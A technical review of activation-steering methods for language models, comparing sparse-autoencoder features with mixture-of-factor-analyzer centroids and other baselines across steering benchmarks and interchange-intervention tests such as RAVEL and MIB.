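They treated each feature as a simple classifier, which predicted that a post had a certain tag if the feature was active on more than a threshold fraction of the post's tokens. They tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and kept the best one for each pair of feature and tag.

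The usual measure of such predictions is the F1 score. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted posts that have the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that the feature picks out). F1 depends on how common the tag is, which makes scores for different tags hard to compare. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore used a calibrated version:

F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), with w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

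TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, FP is the number of untagged posts that it picks out, and FN is the number of tagged posts that it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag. The weight w adjusts the score to what it would be if a share π₀ of the posts had the tag. With π₀ set to 0.001, picking out untagged posts lowers the score heavily.

For example, suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so w is about 10. One feature picks out 60 of them and 20 other posts. Another picks out only 40 of them, but just one other post. Ordinary F1 prefers the first feature, by 0.67 to 0.57. Calibrated F1 prefers the second, by 0.53 to 0.33. So the calibrated score favours features that are active on little except the topic, even if they miss many posts about it. (Jørgensen and Hansen say that a low π₀ helped tremendously, but ordinary F1 also did well once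 they had raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50. The calibration may not be essential.)

They dropped rare tags and then removed features with a low output score, a quick estimate of whether amplifying a feature promotes the tokens its decoder vector points to. They kept the 50 best remaining pairs and clamped each feature in the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, at layer 17 or 32, while the model answered 20 AlpacaEval instructions.

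Jørgensen and Hansen plot the scores without giving exact figures. In several forums, the average score was about the same as AxBench's score for LoRA, far above AxBench's scores for SAEs but still below prompting. They tuned their settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums were a fair test of whether the method generalises.

With an "alcohol" feature turned up, for example, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir", then reminded the user to drink responsibly. This response scored 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. The concept rating was 2, but the instruct rating was 0, so the overall score was 0.

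### Where the improvement comes from

Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once, so the improvement over AxBench has several possible sources.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each feature. Wu and colleagues describe doing much the same for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that they used a single strength for all features. The studies differ mainly in how much data they used to choose the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen divided their 20 responses into four parts and repeatedly chose the strength using some parts and scored it on the rest. Each choice would then rest on about 15 responses, compared with five for Wu and colleagues, which should make it more reliable.

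They didn't test the effect of tuning separately, but they did run a baseline on 100 random features with Neuronpedia descriptions, and its scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. If they tuned the steering strengths for this baseline in the same way, which seems likely, better tuning contributed little.

Some of the improvement comes from which features the method selects. With their Neuronpedia descriptions restored, the selected features steered better than the random ones, whose descriptions came from the same source. This remained true without the output score, which made only a modest difference.

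The improvement from selection is a little surprising, because Wu and colleagues found that steering got slightly worse when they used labelled data to pick features that detect a concept well. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, even if none was a good match, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could search all the features and tags and keep only the best matches. Their result shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well under a simple name, but there may not be one for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards.

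The rest of the improvement presumably comes from the tags, which can name the feature more accurately or be easier concepts to write about. Prompting, which doesn't use the feature at all, also scored clearly better with tags than with Neuronpedia descriptions. So part of the improvement has nothing to do with SAEs. A tag such as "dinosaur" is easier to work into a text than a long description of a pattern.

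Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier names can't be the full explanation. Prompting had much higher concept ratings than feature steering with the random features, but this gap mostly closed with their own features. Their argument is reasonable, although ratings stop at 2, so prompting may have had less room to improve.

The easier concepts are a bigger problem for the comparison with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where the concepts were Neuronpedia descriptions, and didn't train LoRA on the tags. If tags are easier for prompting, they are probably easier for LoRA too, so the "on a par with LoRA" result compares SAE features on easier concepts with LoRA on harder ones.

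The SAEs in AxBench had more features active per token than the ones Jørgensen and Hansen used. Earlier work had suggested that sparser SAEs steer better, but Jørgensen and Hansen tried both kinds and found little difference.

Their method is also supervised, because finding the useful features required thousands of hand-tagged posts. This removes some of its advantage over difference in means, which works with 144 examples per concept. The method still has the advantage that researchers can name many features at once with one labelled dataset, and the search may match features to tags that nobody would have thought to try.

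The judge, a language model that rates the texts, adds some uncertainty. With a "Spain" feature turned up, the steered model wrote a code example with comments in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for concept. With a "training" feature turned up, the steered model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), which also got 0. Louapre noticed the same strictness, as references to Paris or to a large metal structure sometimes didn't count. In a small trial, Danish students rated some texts more generously than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

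The result may not carry over to other models, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried steering Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from Llama Scope, but it did not work well.

### Can an SAE find the features inside a working vector?

Running a working steering vector through the SAE's encoder to choose features gives misleading results. In earlier studies, some of the resulting features had no apparent connection with the behaviour, and vectors rebuilt from the features often steered worse than the originals.

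Mayne and colleagues worked out why by studying a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They ran the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 on 340 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt ended with the corrigible answer to a multiple-choice question and the other with the alternative. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's layer 14 activations on the two prompts.

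They then passed the corrigibility vector and a vector of zeros through the encoder. The results were nearly the same, even though the zero vector contains no information and a sensible decomposition of it would have no active features. Feature 4888 had the highest value in both, at 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zero vector. Feature 15603 came second, at 36.34 and 35.94.

The cause is the encoder's bias. Ordinary activations contain a large component that is present whatever the text, and it is strongly negative in the direction that feature 4888 detects. During training, the SAE learned a bias of 86.20 to cancel this component, so the feature is normally close to zero. A difference in means subtracts one set of activations from another, which removes the constant component, but the encoder still adds the bias. Scaling up the steering vector doesn't help, because it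 can't restore the missing component.

The lack of negative feature values caused further errors. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% had higher values on the prompts without corrigible answers. The steering vector should reduce these features, but the decomposition sets them to zero, which makes them seem irrelevant.

A missing negative value can also make the wrong feature appear active. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the non-corrigible prompts and not on the corrigible ones, so the steering vector points away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either. But the two features point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.82), so a vector that points away from 14004 also points towards 3517, and the SAE gives 3517 a positive activation. Someone who used this decomposition to choose a feature for steering would pick one that has little to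 do with the prompts.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations for both prompts in each pair, then subtracting the feature values. They left testing this to future work. With this method, the encoder receives only the kind of activation it was trained on, and the differences can be negative, but each pair involves two reconstructions, each with its own error.

When a rebuilt vector fails to steer, the SAE's dictionary may still contain the directions that made the original work. The encoder computed the wrong values, and better ones might have rebuilt the vector from the same dictionary, so the failure is not strong evidence against SAE directions.

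### Are the directions at fault, or the names?

Jørgensen and Hansen's results are the best evidence that choosing and naming features is a large part of the problem. They used features from an existing SAE and didn't train new vectors. If those features steer well under one set of names, the low scores of other features under automatic descriptions don't show that SAE directions steer poorly in general.

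Automatic descriptions record what activates a feature and not what it causes, a problem that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) takes up. Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature may be a partial example. The tokens that its decoder vector promotes most directly include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and nothing to do with Paris. (The feature still steered towards the tower to some extent, presumably through the later layers.)

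There is also favourable evidence from indirect object identification (IOI), a narrow task where naming features is hardly an issue. The model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) found that SAE features performed about as well as supervised ones for editing the model's activations. The researcher already knows that the model has to track which names appear and where. The edit also has to change only one prediction, so it can't degrade a longer text.

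Some of the evidence does count against the directions. ReFT-r1's training, unlike standard SAE training, takes a vector's effect on the output into account, so we would expect its vectors to steer better. On AxBench they did, by a factor of about three. Wrong descriptions could explain some of this gap, but they can't easily explain the Eiffel Tower result, where the feature had a suitable name and steering with it still damaged the text before having much effect.

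It would help to compare ReFT-r1, difference in means and SAE features on the same Stack Exchange tags, choosing strengths by the same procedure. Every method would then have equally simple concepts and accurate names, so any remaining gap in performance would come from the vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen compared only feature steering and prompting this way.

All the AxBench-style scores above come from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with at most 9 billion parameters, and they mostly concern topics. A topic is an easy target because a model can mention it in one sentence without changing the rest of the answer, as with the warning about alcohol. Steering towards flattery or caution would have to change the answer itself. *LangFIR* (2026) studies another of these broader properties, the language a model writes in, and uses text in a single language to look for the relevant SAE features. However,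 language is unusually easy to check. It is harder to say what a correct feature name would be for behaviours like corrigibility, so the naming problem may well be worse for them.

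## How well do mixture components steer, and is the comparison fair?

MFA centroids usually steered better than SAE features in the experiment by Shafran and colleagues, which is still the main evidence on how well MFAs steer. On Gemma-2-2B, the centroids' median score was about twice as high. But the two methods steered in different ways and towards different concepts, so part of the gap may come from those differences rather than from better candidates.

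### 250 centroids against 250 features

Shafran and colleagues compared three sizes of MFA with one public SAE at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each setting, they drew 250 centroids or SAE features at random, without screening the candidates for either method.

They used each candidate to steer the model as it continued the words "I think that". They tried 14 steering strengths and sampled eight continuations of at most 50 tokens at each strength. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for concept and fluency, and each candidate's final score came from its best strength.

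To steer with MFAs, the researchers moved the activation part of the way towards the centroid (interpolation). For SAEs, they added a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the activation. Some SAE features suppress the concept in their description, so they also tried subtracting each vector and kept whichever sign worked better. For concepts taken from the SAE descriptions, they also tried adding difference-in-means vectors to the activation.

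### Higher scores, from a low base

On Gemma, the median centroid scored roughly twice as high as the median SAE feature. On Llama, it scored about a third higher on average, with layer 8 as an exception that lowered the average. The SAE steered relatively well at layer 8 even though that was the only layer where its reconstruction error was suspiciously high. Centroids also beat difference in means in most settings.

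Larger MFAs didn't steer consistently better. Shafran and colleagues suggest that extra components mainly split broad concepts into narrower ones, which the centroids still represent well. Someone who wants to try steering with an MFA could therefore start with 1,000 components, which take less compute to train and less time to look through. A larger MFA would mainly offer more concepts to choose from.

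Prompting and ReFT-r1 probably still steer better than centroids. On Gemma, centroids matched both methods on the concept score but had lower fluency scores, so their overall score should be lower. The researchers don't claim a match on Llama, which suggests that centroids had lower concept scores there.

They plot the main scores without giving exact values, but they do give averages for a smaller test at layer 18 of Gemma. Centroids averaged 0.24 and SAE features 0.195, on a scale that goes up to 2. As with AxBench, no single text can score between 0 and 1, so if the researchers scored each text separately, at most 24% of the texts steered with centroids scored above zero, even at the best strength. (It isn't clear whether they scored texts separately or averaged the ratings first.)

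### Keeping the best strength rewards luck

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose each steering strength using five responses and scored it on five others. Shafran and colleagues don't describe a split like this. If they used the same continuations to choose the strength and to score it, every score is somewhat too high.

A hypothetical candidate that does nothing shows how large this effect could be. If 3% of texts mention its concept by chance and score 1, its true average is 0.03. But an experimenter who samples eight texts at each of 14 strengths and keeps the set with the highest average will report about 0.16 on average. An SAE feature is tried with both signs, which gives 28 sets and raises the expected reported score to 0.19.

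The 3% is invented, and the real rate depends on how common the concepts are. But the example shows that a score near 0.2 could owe much to chance. It also shows that trying both signs, which is meant to rescue features that work in reverse, gives SAEs a slight advantage beyond that.

The sampling settings could increase the role of luck. At each step, the model chose only among the most likely tokens that together held 30% of the probability, often just one token. Some sets of eight continuations were probably nearly identical, so one lucky text could count several times.

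The published baselines don't include a random vector. Steering with one and scoring the results in the same way would show how much of each score is due to chance.

### More of the concept, slightly less fluency

The introduction to *From Directions to Regions* claims a typical twofold gain in both coherence and conceptual alignment. The appendix supports only the second half of this. Centroids had higher concept scores than SAE features in every setting, but their average fluency was lower in all 12 comparisons:

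| Method | Gemma, layer 6 | Gemma, layer 18 | Llama, layer 8 | Llama, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Difference in means | 1.002 | 1.003 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| SAE | 0.967 | 1.004 | 0.938 | 0.962 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.927 | 0.958 | 0.933 | 0.863 |
| MFA, 1,000 regions | 0.869 | 0.897 | 0.935 | 0.954 |
| MFA, 8,000 regions | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| MFA, 32,000 regions | 0.841 | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.892 |

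On Gemma, steering with centroids scored 10% to 16% lower on fluency than steering with the SAE. On Llama, the gap was at most 7%, and with 1,000 regions it was under 1%. The smallest of the three MFAs produced the most fluent text at every layer, which is another reason to start with it.

Even prompting scored only about 1 out of 2 for fluency, so a score of 1 seems normal for this setup, possibly because the continuations stop after 50 tokens, often mid-sentence. With fluency at 1, the best possible overall score is 1.33.

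Centroids may harm fluency less than the table suggests. The table gives each candidate's fluency at the strength with the best overall score. If a feature never produces its concept, it scores zero at every strength, and the choice between strengths is arbitrary. If ties are broken by choosing the weakest strength, the feature gets a high fluency score because such weak steering barely changes the output. A method with more failures would then look more fluent.

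The loss of fluency also has little effect on the overall score. If a candidate averages 0.2 for concept, the harmonic mean of the averages is 0.333 with a fluency of 1 and 0.324 with a fluency of 0.85. When concept scores are this low, the overall score mostly measures concept. This favors a method that gives up some fluency to express more of the concept, as MFAs seem to.

### Interpolation or addition?

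Shafran and colleagues chose how to steer with each method by trying both ways at layer 18 of Gemma. They used 100 centroids from the largest MFA and 100 SAE features, none of which appeared in the main experiment. The average scores were:

| | Interpolation | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroids | 0.24 | 0.124 |
| SAE features | 0.177 | 0.195 |

Centroids outperform SAE features by 36% when both methods use interpolation, but SAE features outperform centroids by 57% when both use addition. The main experiment used the better option for each method. This is reasonable, since anyone using the methods would do the same, but it means the centroids' advantage depends on interpolation.

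With each method at its best, the centroids' average is 23% higher, well short of double. The gap of 0.045 could be chance, since it is only about one and a half times its standard error, assuming that the reported spreads of 0.20 and 0.21 are standard deviations across candidates. The main experiment, with 250 candidates per setting, is more reliable, but its averages would be useful as well as its medians.

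A median can double while the average rises much less. Suppose five SAE features score 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and five centroids score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The median doubles from 0.1 for SAE features to 0.2 for centroids, but the average rises only from 0.19 to 0.24, and the best candidate is an SAE feature. We don't know whether the real scores look like this. If they do, centroids are better for someone who picks a candidate at random, but SAE features may be better for someone who can test many and keep the best.

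The difference between the two ways of using a centroid is also less clear than it seems. We can rewrite interpolation as

(1 − α)x + αμ = (1 − α) × [x + (α / (1 − α)) μ]

The expression in square brackets is ordinary addition with a strength of α/(1 − α), so interpolating with α = 0.4 is the same as adding 0.67 times the centroid and shrinking the result to 60% of its length. Gemma and Llama rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so the next layer receives practically the same input with or without the shrinking. The length still matters somewhat because later layers add their own results to the vector before the next rescaling.

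Addition may have scored only half as much as interpolation partly because of the strengths tested. For adding centroids, the researchers seem to have reused the list of strengths for SAE vectors, which runs from 0.4 to 100. Unless they shortened the centroids first, only two of these 14 strengths add less than one whole centroid, whereas ten of the 14 interpolation strengths are equivalent to adding less than one. The list may therefore have missed the useful strengths for addition. The researchers conclude that centroids mainly encode absolute positions. They may be right, but this test is weak evidence for it.

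The SAE half of the test has a similar problem. Interpolation lowered the SAE score from 0.195 to 0.177, which is well within the margin of error, though Shafran and colleagues describe it as a sharp drop. They don't say what length they gave the decoder vector before interpolating towards it. SAE decoder vectors often have a length of 1, and Gemma's activations at this layer are far longer, since the SAE's reconstruction error alone has a typical length of about 100. If they used a vector that short, interpolating towards it would do little except shrink the activation, which the next layer would then rescale. The score of 0.177 would then be close to the score for no steering, and the SAE features' 0.195 would be barely above it.

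### Each method had its own list of concepts

The experiment scored each candidate against its own description, so centroids and SAE features never had to produce the same concepts. For centroids, the researchers had a language model summarise passages with high likelihood under the centroid's region, but for SAE features they used existing descriptions from Neuronpedia.

Some concepts are easier to put into a text than others. For example, it is easier to mention "sleep" after "I think that" than to include a particular use of a comma in legal documents. Jørgensen and Hansen found that even prompting scored better when they replaced Neuronpedia descriptions with simple tags. If the descriptions of centroids are simpler on average, centroids would score higher without steering any better. One could check this by running prompting separately on both lists of concepts. If prompting also did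 better on the centroids' list, part of the MFA's advantage would come from the concepts.

The comparison with difference in means has the same weakness. The researchers could have fixed it by training the difference-in-means vectors on the centroid descriptions as well as the SAE descriptions, which would have given both methods the same concepts.

The descriptions may also fit centroids better because of how centroids steer. *Steering grids* argues that a description of an SAE feature written from its top passages can name an "activation regime" instead of a direction with a causal effect. Steering with a centroid moves the activation towards the regime where its top passages lie, so an automatic description has a better chance of matching the effect. This would be a real advantage of MFAs for anyone who relies on automatic descriptions, but it would not mean that well-described SAE directions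 steer badly.

Random sampling treats both methods alike, but it measures only the typical candidate. The SAE for Gemma has 65 times as many features as the smallest MFA has centroids. If 5% of those features steer well, that is more than 3,000, or about three times the total number of centroids in that MFA. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results from SAE features they had selected than from random ones, so skipping this selection probably puts SAEs at a disadvantage in a comparison meant to guide practice. Nobody has tested how much centroids would gain from a similar selection.

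### Three words of context

Interpolation scales down everything already in the activation, including information about the preceding text. Little is lost when that text is only "I think that". But if a user asks for a recipe that mentions baseball, interpolation could weaken the information that the user wants a recipe. The experiment didn't test this because it used only one prompt and didn't score how well the model followed instructions.

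Both choices probably favour MFAs. Strong SAE steering also damages instruction-following, as the Eiffel Tower experiment showed, so we can't say how much the ranking would change with different choices. But the risk of such damage seems greater for a method that replaces part of the activation than for one that adds to it.

The single prompt also limits what we can infer from the scores about other text. A strength chosen for "I think that" may be wrong elsewhere, just as the best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature varied between instructions. This applies to both methods, although interpolation reduces the risk somewhat because it can't overshoot the centroid.

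### Would K-means have done as well?

The steering experiment used the centroids of the MFAs and ignored their loadings. K-means also produces centroids and takes much less work to train. Shafran and colleagues compared the two methods on reconstruction, but did not report any steering experiments with K-means centroids.

This omission makes it hard to credit the MFA for the result. The loadings influence where the centroids are and which passages count as typical of a region, so MFA centroids could be better steering targets. But the average of any coherent cluster might work just as well. In that case, the experiment would be evidence for steering towards cluster averages, and the local directions would matter only for other uses.

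Steering towards a centroid is also more like steering with a difference in means than the terms "location" and "direction" suggest. At the last word of a fixed prompt, the steering vector μ − x is the average of many activations, μ, minus one particular activation, x. Difference in means subtracts the average of neutral texts instead of x. Its average of the texts that show the concept is also a location to move towards, but the researchers tested interpolation only for centroids and SAE features.

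### An independent test with shared concepts

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment. The closest independent test is *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), which compares ten methods on concepts with many instances, such as animals, countries and days of the week. It avoids two of the problems above because every method has to produce the same concepts and the scores include instruction-following.

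The researchers trained their own MFAs on The Pile and used existing SAEs. For each concept, they used labelled examples to pick the best-matching MFA region or set of SAE features. They then drew random points from that region, or from the space spanned by the features' decoder vectors, and interpolated towards each point while a chat model answered instructions from AlpacaEval. Steering was strongest at the start of each answer, then faded. A judge model, Qwen-3.6-27B, gave the usual three ratings. The researchers added a fourth score for diversity, which is higher when the answers mention many different animals, for example, than when they keep mentioning cats.

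The averages over six concepts for Gemma-3-1B include these (the last column is the harmonic mean of the first three ratings, as in AxBench):

| Method | Concept | Fluency | Instruct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, several directions | 1.64 | 1.87 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| MFA | 1.37 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Random directions around the concept's average | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 0.84 |
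| Prompting | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| SAE | 0.63 | 1.44 | 1.45 | 0.43 |

The MFA scored about twice as high as the SAE, which matches the original result for a different Gemma model. Here the MFA was also more fluent than the SAE and followed instructions almost as well, so the worry about interpolation and context looks less serious. Prompting did unusually badly because the model is small, but on larger models it beat the other methods in most cases.

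The sampling put SAEs at a disadvantage. To draw a point, Appapogu and colleagues multiplied each selected decoder vector by a random number from a normal distribution centred on zero. About half of these numbers are negative, and a negative number pushes the point away from the feature's concept. SAE values are never negative, and nobody would normally steer towards a concept this way. The SAE's points were also centred on the origin, while the MFA's were centred on the region's centroid. When the researchers moved other methods' points from the origin to the concept's average, the scores rose consistently, so much of the gap between MFA and SAE could come from the choice of centre.

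The random-directions baseline supports this explanation. It takes the average activation for the concept, computed from labelled examples, and adds displacements in random directions. On Gemma-3-1B, its overall score is close to the MFA's, so most of the benefit there seems to come from moving to the right place, with the learned directions adding little. The baseline did substantially worse on the other three models, where the directions presumably matter more.

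Difference in means, which also moved towards the labelled average, did better than the MFA. In the experiment by Shafran and colleagues, it used addition and usually did worse than the MFA. We can't compare the scores directly, but a supervised average would probably have been a stronger baseline than the supervised direction they used.

Appapogu and colleagues also report results for days of the week in four models, this time including diversity in the overall score:

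| Model | MFA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.34 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.55 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 1.40 |

The MFA scores higher in three models and much lower in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in the original experiment. A harmonic mean this low means that at least one of the four ratings was very low. The chosen region might have been a poor match for the concept, or it might have covered only one day, which would give almost no diversity. The second explanation would fit the evidence that Llama represents the days in separate places. An SAE is less prone to this problem because the researchers could combine up to four of its features for this concept, but they used only one MFA region.

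### Two concepts at once

All of these experiments steer towards one concept at a time. It is easy to try steering towards two with SAE features by adding both decoder vectors, but there is no equally natural method for centroids. One could interpolate towards the midpoint between a "baseball" centroid and a "French" centroid, but activations there may not make the model write about baseball in French.

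MFAs show the same limitation when they reconstruct activations that combine several things. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of vision models, reports that an MFA's reconstruction levelled off at an R² of about 0.47, so it explained less than half of the variance. The study attributes this to the assumption that each activation comes from a single component. An MFA can divide responsibility for an activation between several components, but this expresses uncertainty about which one is correct, and a weighted average of components is different from their sum. The study doesn't test steering, but its argument gives another reason to doubt that averaging two centroids would combine their concepts.

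### Do local offsets steer?

Unlike ordinary clustering, an MFA also finds directions within each region, but there is much less evidence that these directions steer than that centroids do. Shafran and colleagues list the tokens that individual loadings make most likely. In a Gemma region for the word "developing", for example, one loading promotes "symptoms", "leukemia" and "jaundice", as in developing a disease; another promotes "countries", "nations" and "continent", as in developing countries; and a third promotes "prophylactic", "assays" and "analgesic", as in developing a drug. In a region for "secure", the loadings separate uses related to email accounts, cryptography and fastening one object to another.

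The lists are encouraging because the themes are clear and fit their regions. But the researchers present them as qualitative evidence, and they chose which examples to show, with only three of the ten loadings in each region. The lists also describe only the next token. A vector can make "leukemia" more likely as the next word without leading to a readable paragraph about illness, and no judge scored any text generated with the loadings.

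The paper also reports that loadings often promote their narrower theme even when the activation starts outside their region. If this holds up, many loadings would work as ordinary steering vectors, much like SAE features, and users could add them without first moving the activation to the centroid. It would also weaken the case for calling these directions local. An experimenter could test this properly by adding the same loading inside and outside its region and comparing the results.

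The random points in *MAxBench* did include local offsets, since they came from the whole region, but the scores don't separate the effect of the offset from the effect of the centroid. Nobody seems to have benchmarked steering with loadings alone, although they make up ten of every eleven vectors in the MFAs that Shafran and colleagues trained.

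## Do the components carry variables that the model computes with?

The steering benchmarks relied on a language model's ratings of the text. Another kind of experiment uses tasks with a single correct answer to check whether part of an activation holds a particular piece of information that the model later uses, such as which continent a city is on.

### Copying part of an activation

The experimenter starts with a guess about how the model solves a task and writes it down as a small causal model, with variables and rules that connect them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of adding two-digit numbers. One variable is the carry, which is 1 for 17 + 25, because 7 and 5 make more than 9, and 0 for 30 + 47. Computing 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 would give 32 instead of 42.

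An interchange intervention makes the same swap inside the language model. The experimenter runs the model on both sums, copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the model now answers 32, this is evidence that the copied part holds the carry. The score is the percentage of input pairs for which the language model gives the answer the causal model predicts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues use only pairs where the model gets both original answers right.

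This needs no strength setting, unlike ordinary steering, because the copied values come from a real input. But a low score can mean either that the method failed to find the variable or that the model doesn't have it. No method in the benchmark did better than chance at finding the carry variable in Gemma-2-2B, and the researchers point out that the model may not have one.

### Moving Paris to Asia

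*RAVEL* (2024) introduced a test of whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing the others. For example, to replace Paris's continent with Tokyo's, we run the model on "Paris is on the continent of" and on a sentence that mentions Tokyo. We then copy the part of the activation that we think holds the continent from the Tokyo run into the Paris run. The model should now answer "Asia". When we make the same change in "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French".

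A method that copies nothing leaves the other attributes alone but fails to change the target attribute. Replacing the whole activation at "Paris" with the one from "Tokyo" probably changes all of them. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, scores changing the target ("cause") and preserving the other attributes ("isolation") separately, then averages the two scores. MIB combines both requirements in one set of prompts. Only half of the prompts are about the attribute that the experimenter is trying to change, so a method that does nothing still gets about half the answers right.

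The other task is multiple choice (MCQA). A typical question says that a box is brown, asks what colour it is, and offers four colours labelled A to D. In the proposed causal model, the language model first works out the *position* of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. To tell the two variables apart, the benchmark also changes the letters. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, D, in the original question and the third option, F, in the other question. Copying only the position should produce C, the third letter of the original question, while copying the letter would produce F.

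### Masks and learned subspaces

An SAE or MFA divides an activation into parts, but nothing in its training identifies the part for "continent". The benchmark finds it with desiderata-based masking (DBM), which learns a yes-or-no choice for each part. For an SAE, the masked swap is

zᵢ′ = mᵢzᵢ(Tokyo) + (1 − mᵢ)zᵢ(Paris)

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and mᵢ is 1 if the mask selects that feature and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the mask until the swaps produce the answers that the causal model predicts. This takes labelled examples, so although the SAE features are unsupervised, the choice between them is not. The same applies to principal components and to the parts of an MFA. DBM can also work directly on the raw coordinates of the activation, and the scores labelled "DBM" below come from this version.

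Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the labels to learn the directions themselves. It looks for a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix V, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies in their span:

h′ = h(Paris) + VVᵀ(h(Tokyo) − h(Paris))

For example, suppose the activation is (1, 3) for Paris and (5, 2) for Tokyo, and the model stores the continent along the direction (0.6, 0.8), where their values are 3.0 and 4.6. DAS can change Paris's activation to (1.96, 4.28), which has Tokyo's value along this direction and keeps Paris's value along the perpendicular direction. A mask over raw coordinates can only produce (5, 3), (1, 2) or a complete copy of Tokyo's activation, all of which change the perpendicular value. A mask over an SAE's features could do better, but only if the SAE had already learned a suitable direction.

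DAS is therefore a useful standard for the unsupervised methods, though not an upper limit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition based on MIB, reports substantial improvements from methods that use non-linear functions.

### The scores

Shafran and colleagues ran MFAs on both tasks and took the other methods' scores from MIB. They left out the score for copying the whole activation, which the last column below gives from the MIB paper. All figures are percentages for the best layer.

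| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 | 62 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 56 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 57 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 | 77 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 | 62 |
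| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 | 57 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 53 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 68 |

On RAVEL, the MFA beats PCA and the SAE in every case, beats DBM in five of six cases, and scores slightly higher than DAS on continents. These are strong results for a method that finds its regions and directions without labels. The SAE does poorly, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than raw coordinates for locating these variables.

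The RAVEL scores make the methods look more effective than they are, because doing nothing already scores well. At the last layer of Llama, the SAE and DBM both score 50.7 on countries and 55.9 on languages. The two methods divide the activation in very different ways, so the identical scores suggest that neither mask was changing any answers at that layer. The SAE's best language score in Llama is only one point above that 55.9 baseline, compared with 11 for the MFA and 13 for DAS. The baseline for continents is probably a little above 60, because two cities often share a continent and the right answer then stays the same.

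The MFA compares much less favourably with the other methods on multiple choice. DAS beats it by 12 points in Gemma and 21 in Llama. In Llama, PCA also beats it, by 74.3 to 70.5. In Gemma, the MFA appears to beat PCA by 80.2 to 77.9, but the MIB paper's table gives PCA a score of 81. The validation set has only 50 questions, so these small differences between PCA and the MFA don't mean much.

Copying the whole activation also does nearly as well as the MFA on this task. This is possible if, at some layer, the model has computed the position of the answer but hasn't yet retrieved the letter, so nothing else in the activation would interfere. In Gemma, the MFA's score jumps from 36 at layer 16 to 80 at layer 17, and the other methods' scores jump between the same layers. A high score there is evidence about *where* the model represents the position, but the MFA scores only about three points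 higher than copying the whole activation would.

The choice of layer also affects the comparison with SAEs. Averaged over all of Gemma's layers, the MFA and the SAE both score 51 on multiple choice, because the SAE does slightly better at most of the early layers and the MFA does better from layer 17 onwards. On continents, the MFA still leads, averaging 78 to the SAE's 64.

### Centroids or loadings?

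Shafran and colleagues ran two further tests to find out which parts of an MFA hold the variables.

They first restricted the mask to centroids in Gemma. The RAVEL scores barely moved, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39. They conclude that the region holds most of the information about a city's attributes, while the position of an answer also depends on where an activation lies within its region.

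In the second test, a single factor analyzer with as many loadings as one region replaced the mixture. It matched the MFA on RAVEL but scored only 35.0 on multiple choice in Gemma and 34.8 in Llama.

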